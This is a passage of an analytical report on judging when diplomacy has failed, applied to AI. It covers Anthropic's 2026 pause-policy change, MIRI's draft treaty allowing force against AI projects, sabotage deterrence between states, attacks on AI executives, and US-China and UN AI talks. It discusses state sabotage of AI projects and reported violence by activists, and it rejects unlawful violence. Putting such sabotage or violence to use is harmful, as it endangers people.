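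In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews read a peace plan written by the Israeli government and rated it lower when told it came from the Palestinians. In another study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower if they thought the other side had proposed it. Arab participants and Jewish "hawks", who favour a hard line, also thought that a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. A further study looked at whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who they think wrote them.

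It is partly reasonable to distrust a proposal that an opponent favors, because the opponent knows things you don't and its approval is some evidence against the proposal. But that can't justify rejecting your own government's plan because someone has presented it as the opponent's.

Framing can also change whether people accept a deal. Assouline and Trager (2015), in *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, described a settlement to a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Approval of the same terms depended strongly on whether they were presented as a negotiating defeat for Israel. They argue that people who feel humiliated by an adversary look for signs that the scales have been balanced. A public refusal may therefore reflect how an offer was presented, and the same terms might succeed if presented differently.

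Beliefs about whether an opponent can change matter too. Halperin, Russell and colleagues (2011), in *Promoting the Middle East Peace Process by Changing Beliefs About Group Malleability*, surveyed 500 Israeli Jews and found that those who thought groups could change had more positive attitudes to Palestinians and, through those attitudes, were more willing to compromise. In experiments with 76 Israeli Jews, 59 Palestinian citizens of Israel and 53 Palestinians in the West Bank, some participants in each group read that groups have a fixed nature and others that groups can change, with no mention of the adversary. Those who read that groups can change were more willing to compromise. The experimental samples were small, but Goldenberg, Cohen-Chen and colleagues (2018) tested a longer version of the intervention on 508 Israelis and found effects six months later.

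Someone who believes that a rival will never change will tend to conclude sooner that diplomacy is futile, whatever the rival does. But the belief can be correct about a particular government, and these experiments measured willingness to compromise, not whether such beliefs were accurate.

There is less direct evidence on how claiming that diplomacy is exhausted affects support for war. The nearest experiments concern approval by the UN Security Council. Tago and Ikeda (2015), in *An 'A' for Effort*, presented Japanese respondents with an American military action and varied what happened at the Council. They reported that seeking the Council's approval could raise support even when the attempt failed. If this result generalizes, a government can gain support by visibly trying diplomacy even when it expects to fail. Measuring the effect of the claim itself would require an experiment that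 varied only whether the leader said talks were exhausted.

Most participants in these studies were ordinary citizens reading short descriptions, so the results probably apply more directly to activists and voters than to leaders. A foreign minister reads the full terms, can ask what a clause means, and may have dealt with the other side for years. But leaders must win support for agreements from publics that react in these ways, and long involvement in a conflict can also harden opinions. Few experiments can test cabinet members, so it isn't safe to assume that officials are immune to these reactions.

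### The claim that nobody else will stop

The most common claim that cooperation on AI has failed is that a pause is pointless because China, or a rival laboratory, won't stop. People usually say this to justify continuing a project rather than attacking one, but it is still a claim that cooperation is futile.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that race rhetoric can do harm even if no race is under way. It can make developers insecure enough to cut corners on safety, and it can make it harder for countries to talk to each other. On this account, a leader who predicts that a rival won't cooperate makes that refusal more likely. A real race would add the risk of conflict, and the winner might have too much power.

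In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh, like Rendall and colleagues, saw little evidence that China's government was racing to superintelligence rather than applying AI across its economy. He thought the story of a two-country race had nonetheless become an argument against regulation in the United States. If he was right, people making that argument were citing a refusal to cooperate that China had never made. His evidence concerned Chinese policy at the time, which could change, and would not include secret projects.

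Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows the same reasoning in a company. Since 2023 it had pledged to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough by its own standards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

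Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that governments had become less willing to regulate, that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. In its new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

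These reasons concern a pause by one company while its rivals carry on. They apply much less to a conditional pause, in which a developer offers to stop if named rivals also stop and let outsiders check. The developer loses little if the rivals refuse, because the offer binds nobody until they accept. Anthropic's published reasons were based on its competitors' behaviour and the political climate, not on an offer that competitors had turned down. By September 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace. Calling for restraint is easier than practising it, but their statements suggest that voluntary coordination had stalled in February rather than failed.

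The company may still have been right about the question it answered. A developer with no lead that stops alone probably delays the frontier very little, and its customers and researchers may move to less careful competitors. That conclusion isn't an excuse merely because it is profitable. Conditional offers have problems too. Competitors who agree to limit their output may break competition law, and each would need confidence that the others weren't training in secret. China's government might refuse every such offer, but if American developers had already made one in good faith, the refusal would be evidence for the claim that China won't stop.

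The claim that competitors would make a voluntary pause pointless is most likely to be true when a developer without a lead pauses alone. It is least well supported when speakers extend it to any agreement. Even when the claim is true, regulation and treaties remain untried, and both are ways to bind those competitors.

### Safeguards against a self-serving verdict

A government could write down in advance what would count as failure. For example, it could treat talks as failed only if its rival rejects a halt with inspections on equal terms, then rejects the same terms again when a third country proposes them. That would make it harder to lower the standard on the day it wants to act. But the criterion can be wrong from the start. Under a rule based on months of deadlock, the Korean armistice talks would have counted as failed in October 1952. If the criterion is public, a stalling rival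 can also make just enough concessions to keep it from being met. And the government can always rewrite the criterion, as Anthropic rewrote its own conditions for a pause. Requiring a published reason and a delay of some months before any change would make that harder, though a government that believed it was running out of time to act would resent the delay most.

An outside judge would take the decision away from those who gain by it. A court could fill this role, but so could scientists from several countries, who would assess whether an offer was serious and whether the other side had answered it. Governments can ignore such a judge, as happened in Iraq, where the inspectors asked for more time and the invasion went ahead anyway. Judges may also have interests of their own, as mediators do. Min's figures suggest that outsiders who press for more talks also risk producing insincere ones.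 Min has warned that American pressure for talks over Ukraine was more likely to let Russia blame Ukraine and regroup its forces than to end the war. A judge should therefore be as free to find that talks have become a cover for delay as to ask for more of them.

A record of offers would let others check whether anyone had made a serious proposal. Whoever claimed that talks had failed would have to produce the terms, the date and the reply, much as Ukraine and Belgium did in court. Publishing each offer as it is made could backfire, because the other country's public would think less of a proposal that came from an opponent. Governments also concede more easily in private. Both sides could avoid some of these problems by depositing each offer under seal with a neutral state, which would release the file only if one of them announced that talks had failed. A government could still make offers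 designed to look good in the file, so readers would need to ask whether it could have accepted its own terms.

Finally, officials could be required to estimate, before each round, the probability that the talks will succeed and the probability that force would work. If an adviser gives the talks a 5 per cent chance and an independent forecaster gives them 40, the government knows to investigate why they disagree. Writing down such numbers might have helped in 1904, when Russia was confident of winning a war and Japan put its own chances at even. They could not both have been right. A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because events with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen. But talks raise many smaller questions, such as whether a delegation will bring a draft or accept a visit by inspectors, and a year of forecasts on these would show whose pessimism had been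 accurate. Forecasters outside government would lack secret intelligence, and those inside might adjust their numbers to suit the minister unless someone scored the forecasts and the minister could not choose the forecasters.

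## What proposals to stop AI projects say must fail first

Some people have described when they think states may use force against an AI project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, includes an article on force. In TIME magazine in 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, backed by force. He returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standing threat of sabotage between rival states, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

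| | Draft agreement | Yudkowsky | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Any member state, with a council reviewing the action afterwards | The great powers behind the ban | Any rival state |
| What must come first | Sanctions or similar pressure, except in emergencies | A ban, then an explicit warning | Nothing |
| Evidence needed | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | In 2023, intelligence that a country is building a large cluster of chips | The rival's belief that the risk is unacceptable |
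| Do talks block action? | The drafters' notes imply it, but the article has no such rule | Only until diplomacy has failed, which he does not define | No |

### Force inside a treaty

MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. Members would register their large clusters of AI chips and let inspectors monitor how developers use them. They would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and restrict research that makes AI more capable.

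Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes, against any state or other actor. The member needs credible evidence that the target is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Outside "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", other measures come first, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

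The drafters include force as a deterrent. They expect some governments to wrongly see superintelligence as a prize, and they doubt that a ban would restrain those governments unless others were ready to enforce it. Similar treaties often leave the threat of force implicit, but the drafters prefer to state it, partly because they can then limit it.

A state that acts under the article must publish its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. It may not use the article to seize territory, take resources or change a regime. An Executive Council reviews every action and can call for sanctions against a state that acted without need. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.

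#### What the article leaves open

The draft is much vaguer about when peaceful means have run out. The drafters mention the failure of "all other diplomacy" only in their notes. Article XII lists forms of pressure but not negotiation. Under this article, a state could impose sanctions, lose a vote in the Security Council and then attack while the target was asking for talks. A lawyer could argue that such an attack was not "necessary", but the article doesn't explain what that word requires.

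The standard of evidence is also low. The Council can order an inspection of a suspected site on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, and a member can attack on "credible evidence" of them. These standards are almost the same, although a mistaken inspection does little harm and a mistaken attack could start a war. Lango's standard of clear and convincing evidence would suit the article better.

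The exception for emergencies could make the last-resort condition meaningless, because people who fear superintelligence tend to see every case as urgent. The treaty's complaint procedure suggests a limit on what counts as an emergency. A member accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then orders an inspection, the member must open the site within 24 hours. These deadlines total about six days, plus however long the Council takes to decide. A training run with ten weeks left would allow time for the procedure and for sanctions. But Article XII doesn't require a state to use the complaint procedure first. The drafters hope the procedure's short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

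Each member therefore judges for itself whether the conditions hold. This risks the unilateralist's curse, since the member quickest to see a breach would act first. The review afterwards may not correct a mistaken attack. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would approve inspections by consensus. If it reviewed attacks the same way, either country could block a finding against itself.

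*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a nearly identical text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote. It partly solves this problem because its council has 15 members and decides most questions by majority, so no country has a veto. But this council, too, reviews an attack only after it has happened. A stronger rule would require a majority vote before any attack, unless the inspectors themselves reported that there was no time for one.

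States outside the treaty would have the least protection. They couldn't use the complaint procedure and would have no vote on the Council, yet members could act against them. In the website's version, a state that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked if it later works towards superintelligence. The members' promise not to treat such an attack as aggression can't bind a country that never made it, and obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties. Both drafts cite the Charter's right of self-defence, but a developer that might lose control of its system has not launched an armed attack.

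The website's version also treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. This gives inspectors something to measure, but the size of a training run is a poor guide to danger. MIRI's drafters admit that nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous system, and a developer that merely repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1 would exceed the limit four times over.

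The drafters' precedents show how easily states can get this judgement wrong. They cite the bombing of Iran in June 2025, when another round of talks was scheduled, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 for obstructing weapons inspectors, seven years after it had destroyed its stockpiles. Both cases show that states do use force to stop weapons programmes, but neither is a good example of last resort.

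#### A treaty must come first

Article XII applies only once a treaty exists. The drafters count diplomacy as having failed when one country defies a ban that most of the world has accepted, which is a much narrower event than failing to agree on a ban at all. The adviser in the opening case couldn't rely on the article, because the adviser's government has negotiated only a hotline.

The drafters acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement, and they propose a staged path towards it. Under this report's definitions, the route they describe is stalled. They don't claim that states could use force to impose the ban if nobody signed the agreement.

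### Why Yudkowsky rejects unlawful violence

In TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, including those run by governments and armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He didn't specify what diplomacy had to come before a strike.

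*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is clearer that diplomacy must fail before force is used. Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. Diplomats would tell it to shut the centre down or lose it to conventional weapons. He rejects using nuclear weapons for this. He wants the warning to be blunt because wars often begin when one side fails to foresee how the other will respond, and he cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook polite British warnings for conciliation. But he doesn't explain how long the warning should last, or what reply from North Korea would justify waiting.

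Yudkowsky regards this as law enforcement. In his account, lawful force comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn, so they can avoid it by obeying. One reader objected that states can also be arbitrary, and that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from norms the king had broken. The objection is also relevant to Article XII, because governments can't easily predict force that any member may use on its own judgement.

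#### The argument that violence would not work

Some critics claim that anyone who expects extinction must favour violence by individuals if the law fails. Yudkowsky answers that such violence would not prevent extinction.

A ban has to work everywhere, he argues, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly to Americans as one built in America. Removing any one participant would not stop the work. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the lab, its owners would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one developer, others would buy its chips.

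Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. In many other campaigns partial success is worth having, as when stopping one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. Violence would also lose the campaign public support, and Yudkowsky points to evidence that non-violent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with working police.

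This argument doesn't depend on how certain the danger is. Yudkowsky compares a would-be attacker to a parent who considers killing puppies because their child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

This argument concerns the prospects of success, which is a separate condition from last resort. Under the waiting rule, an action that cannot work leaves the whole expected catastrophe in place and adds its own harm, so it is worse than doing nothing even when talks have no chance. If Yudkowsky is right, an attack would be unjustified even if someone proved that every lawful route had failed.

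The same reasoning weakens the case for a government acting without a treaty. If it destroyed its rival's project, every other project would continue, perhaps including its own. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt worldwide, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On that view, force can help protect a ban that nearly everyone accepts, but it can't replace one. A government that trusted its own project and feared only its rival's would reject this reasoning, and its real aim would then be to stay ahead.

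#### When the law refuses to act

A reader of the essay asked what should happen if lawmakers refuse to act, given how much AI companies can spend on lobbying. One reply was that Yudkowsky expects extinction in that case. Another was that violent opponents of AI would face the armed forces of the United States, China and any other country protecting its developers, and that winning a legislative vote is far easier.

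The objection is right that Yudkowsky offers no fallback if governments never act. But "the law refuses" usually means that one legislature has declined to act at one time, and an activist who claims that cooperation is exhausted also has to show that no other institution will act in time.

Others may think violence is worthwhile even if it only delays the danger, but delay helps only if someone uses the time. If governments would use it to agree on a treaty or pass a law, lawful routes might still work, so violence is not a last resort. If nobody would use it, the same disaster follows a little later. Scientists might use it to make AI safer, but an attack on one company would gain them very little time, because its competitors would carry on. It could also discredit the people asking for a general halt, and so lose more time than it gained.

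Readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also disputed its history. One pointed out that the American revolutionaries won by force, and that violent movements can hide or excuse their violence once they hold power, so the record may make non-violence look more effective than it was. Another replied that Yudkowsky's claim is about places with working police, which excludes most revolutions. A third, who had reviewed research on protests, was 80 per cent confident that violent ones don't work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do. A critic answered that journals may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. Even if that is true, a revolution is a poor comparison for a campaign against superintelligence, which has to change what many governments do at once instead of replacing only one.

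### Sabotage as a standing threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't treat force as a last resort. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that a state's bid for superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether the state kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Each state can expect this, so it has a reason to hold back, much as fear of retaliation has restrained nuclear powers. They think the AI superpowers already deter each other this way, and that the arrangement needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not long treaty negotiations.

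*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't require states to try anything else before sabotaging a rival's AI project. It says a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. The possible responses range from spying to open conflict, although the paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary. The responses are ordered by severity and don't depend on how negotiations are going, so a meeting planned for next month wouldn't rule any of them out.

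This rests on a judgement that one form of cooperation, a voluntary halt, is futile. Armed forces want the capabilities that a halt would forbid, and if nobody could check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The three expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force. They don't base this prediction on offers that states have refused. It also fits awkwardly with their proposals for inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. If such inspections can show a rival that sabotage is unnecessary, they could also help verify a treaty.

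#### Problems with the nuclear comparison

Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage of an AI project would come before any harm and be based on a rival's estimate of where the project was heading. Two governments with honest but different estimates could each think the other had gone far enough to justify sabotage.

Nuclear deterrence is most stable when neither side gains by striking first, but a threat to disable unfinished AI projects may reward striking early, before the rival can hide or protect its work. This would encourage states to argue that they must act before their chance is gone, which is the reasoning that the last-resort requirement is supposed to restrain.

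Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer some of these worries. They think burying a large project wouldn't easily protect it. Construction could take three to five times as long as for a standard data centre, and insiders and hackers could still reach the project. They want rivals to make clear how they would respond at each stage, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also want states to distinguish projects aimed at superintelligence from ordinary AI services, and to agree not to fortify data centres. Their model for that agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences.

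Most of these remedies need negotiation, so a deterrent meant to work without lengthy treaty talks would need something close to a treaty to remain stable. Such treaties can also end, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did after the United States withdrew in 2002.

#### Do threats help talks?

The three argue that a state can use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections. Two past cases offer some support. American troops near Iraq seem to have helped Blix's inspectors get access in 2002 and 2003, and Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below the line Netanyahu had drawn.

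A threat works only if giving in makes an attack less likely. Suppose a government rates the harm of accepting a halt at 20 and the harm of an attack at 60. If it refuses, it expects a 50 per cent chance of attack, so the expected harm of refusing is 30. If accepting cuts that chance to 5 per cent, the expected harm of accepting is 20 + 3, or 23, and the government should accept. If accepting cuts the chance only to 30 per cent, the expected harm is 20 + 18, or 38, and it should refuse. The threat for refusing is the same in both cases, but in the second the government has little reason to believe that a halt will protect it.

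Mutual Assured AI Malfunction makes such reassurance hard to give. Any rival can act on its own belief, so a state that satisfies one rival may still face sabotage from another. Covert sabotage also doesn't clearly communicate what a rival wants, because the developer may mistake the damage for a technical fault.

Inspections also work less well if the inspected state thinks they will help a rival choose targets. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. MIRI's draft could create the same suspicion, because it requires members to declare where their chips are and allows other members to attack them. A threat would probably damage talks least if it came with a specific demand, an offer of equal restraint and a deadline that could be extended while talks made progress.

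### Activists who gave up on peaceful means

A few people outside government have reportedly concluded that peaceful means are exhausted. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Sam Kirchner met Guido Reichstadter through PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty against building powerful AI. Both were interested in civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI doesn't allow, and they became founders of Stop AI.

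Kirchner, a 27-year-old electrical engineer, disappeared in November 2025. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says he told a friend at their last meeting that he was done and that it was too late for non-violence. His friends warned the police that OpenAI's employees might be in danger, and the company's headquarters went into lockdown. He was still missing when the summary appeared in July 2026.

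Omni doesn't report that he attacked anyone. The evidence for what he believed is one friend's memory of a conversation, and he may have been expressing despair rather than a plan. Someone who says "too late" to justify a last resort is claiming that time has run out, without showing that any lawful route has failed. Less than a year after he disappeared, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a slower pace, and Stop AI had begun taking its demonstrations to San Francisco's City Hall. Neither is a law, but both suggest that lawful pressure still had a chance in November 2025.

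On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about extinction from AI, and officers reportedly found a manifesto that named other AI executives. The article doesn't report him saying that peaceful means had run out. Believing that AI could kill everyone doesn't imply that claim, so it shouldn't be attributed to him without evidence.

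Even less is known about the reasons for other attacks. Police arrested two more people for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours, and they reportedly had no connection to the first man. In Indianapolis the same month, according to Omni, an unidentified gunman fired 13 shots at a politician's house and left a note opposing data centres. The note doesn't show that the gunman had tried anything else first.

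Transformer suggests that a radicalised young man might see such an attack as the lesser of two evils, and compares his reasoning to the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. If Yudkowsky is right, the comparison fails because pulling the lever diverts the trolley, but harming one executive would not change the course of any AI project.

The main campaigns reject violence. PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home, along with all other violence and intimidation. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum over the previous couple of years. Yudkowsky writes that the movement's leaders are all begging their supporters not to be violent. Stop AI describes its own protests as non-violent.

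Campaigners disagree more about breaking the law peacefully. Stop AI has blockaded OpenAI's entrance, for which a jury convicted Kaufmyn, while PauseAI keeps to lawful protest. Some drastic steps are lawful and harm nobody else. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Days later another campaigner, inspired by him, began protesting outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Morgan reports that neither company responded. This is evidence that the companies would not yield to that protest, but legislators, courts and voters might still respond to other pressure.

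Some of the people urging campaigners towards violence are their opponents. Yudkowsky describes posts in which supporters of faster AI development taunted campaigners for not acting on their beliefs, though he notes that others on that side objected. He thinks the taunts came from people who expected violence to help their cause. If so, opponents of regulation can gain when a campaigner declares too early that lawful means have failed.

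Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, a report for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, identifies a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. Critics may take that gap to mean that advocates don't believe their own warnings. Yudkowsky compares the advocates to people who feared nuclear war after 1945 and worked for international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines, because such attacks would not have stopped the bomb from spreading. Someone who fears extinction can consistently refuse violence if they think that lawful pressure might still work and that an attack would make it less likely to succeed.

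## The record of AI talks, laws, pledges and campaigns to December 2026

The record helps show whether lawful pressure on AI developers can still work. By early December 2026, talks, laws, pledges and campaigns had each produced something, but none had produced a rule that requires a developer to stop building more powerful systems. Governments have refused some of the missing measures, and much of the rest has never been formally proposed to them.

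### Talks between the United States and China

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that this would be a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). In July, officials expected the first round in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which called it the first such dialogue under Trump's administration.

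On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it. The White House also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump's administration says "super intelligence" where most people say AI, so the dialogue won't necessarily cover systems that greatly exceed human ability.

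The channel still lacks most of what it needs to operate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and hire technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, getting into computers in either country without permission. As of 17 November, no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

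#### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour. American officials described more agreement than Chinese ones did. Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day he promised "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

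The state-run Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation, but its account mentions no specific mechanism that the two leaders agreed on (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). So the evidence for the guardrails is mainly Trump's word. His account and the Chinese one are compatible, since Xi may have agreed only to a phrase that commits him to nothing.

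The principle about military operations has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend this to every major operation. It would do little for a government that fears a laboratory losing control of its system, because it covers how armies use AI, not what developers build.

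#### Chip controls during the talks

Three days before the summit, the American commerce department again restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. The new rules cover remote access, including through overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

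The controls could help talks if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspected limits on training. No American official has publicly made that offer. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has less reason to accept limits on its own developers. Still, neither president cancelled the meeting, which is some evidence that the talks can survive a serious dispute.

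Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Other experts who spoke to VOA had low expectations for November. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

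The record from May to November shows progress on communication, but talks on limits to what developers may build have hardly begun. Neither government has publicly proposed a halt or a cap to the other, so the claim that Beijing or Washington would refuse one is still a prediction. Good evidence of failure would be one side rejecting a limit with inspections when the other proposed it, and again when a third country did. An agreed alert threshold would be evidence of progress, as would a first warning that the other side answered. Silence on the channel during a serious incident would suggest that even the progress on communication had failed.

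#### The meeting in Miami

The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), but on another occasion he said only that China would send someone (*Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația*, 2026).

The summit is unlikely to produce AI safety rules. The United States, as host, has cut the G20's sixteen working groups to four tracks. AI is on the agenda as an innovation to promote, alongside deregulation and energy, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, quoted sources who saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. In their private meeting, the two presidents also have to discuss tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires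 in January. If they publish a text on guardrails, the verdict on limits could change within days. If they don't, little can be concluded, because they had other business and had met only four weeks earlier.

### The United Nations

The wider international route has more supporters, but they do not include the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced models, which 22 leaders endorsed. The leaders want developers to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia and the president of the European Commission signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight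 of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, and that the call is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

Two days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international safety standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common tests, better verification and a system for reporting serious incidents. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said countries should build their own expertise and share good practice (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Trump had already told the General Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times'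 *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments. They can inform governments but can't oblige them to do anything. On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it.

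A global regulator that includes the United States has almost no chance before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A government that expects the danger before then should count that option as failed, and others can call it stalled. But Trump treats a deal with Xi differently from a world body, and he announced one within a day of repeating his opposition to the other. The 22 leaders could also negotiate rules among themselves and apply them to any company that wants to sell in their countries. A published draft of such rules would show that the UN's supporters had moved from statements to negotiation, though an American or Chinese signature would matter much more.

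### What a missed deadline proves

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines for AI, meaning uses and behaviour that no government or company should ever allow. They also wanted the red lines to be effectively enforced. A year later the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for red lines (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). As of early December 2026 no such agreement is in sight, and campaigners will soon be able to say that governments missed the deadline.

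They will be right, but the fact proves little, because the people asking for an agreement set the deadline, not the governments that would have to make one. Suppose again that a government is 60 per cent confident that talks are live. If live talks had only a 5 per cent chance of meeting a date this ambitious, a missed deadline lowers that confidence to 59 per cent. If the negotiators had set the date themselves, and live talks had a 70 per cent chance of meeting it, a missed deadline would lower it to 31 per cent. Anyone who cites a missed deadline should therefore say who set it and how often serious negotiators meet dates like it.

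Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for opening negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. On 21 November a UN conference in Geneva instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and campaigners said most countries supported work towards a treaty. But the conference decides by consensus, and the campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that states had settled for talking about the problem "for the 14th year" (Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

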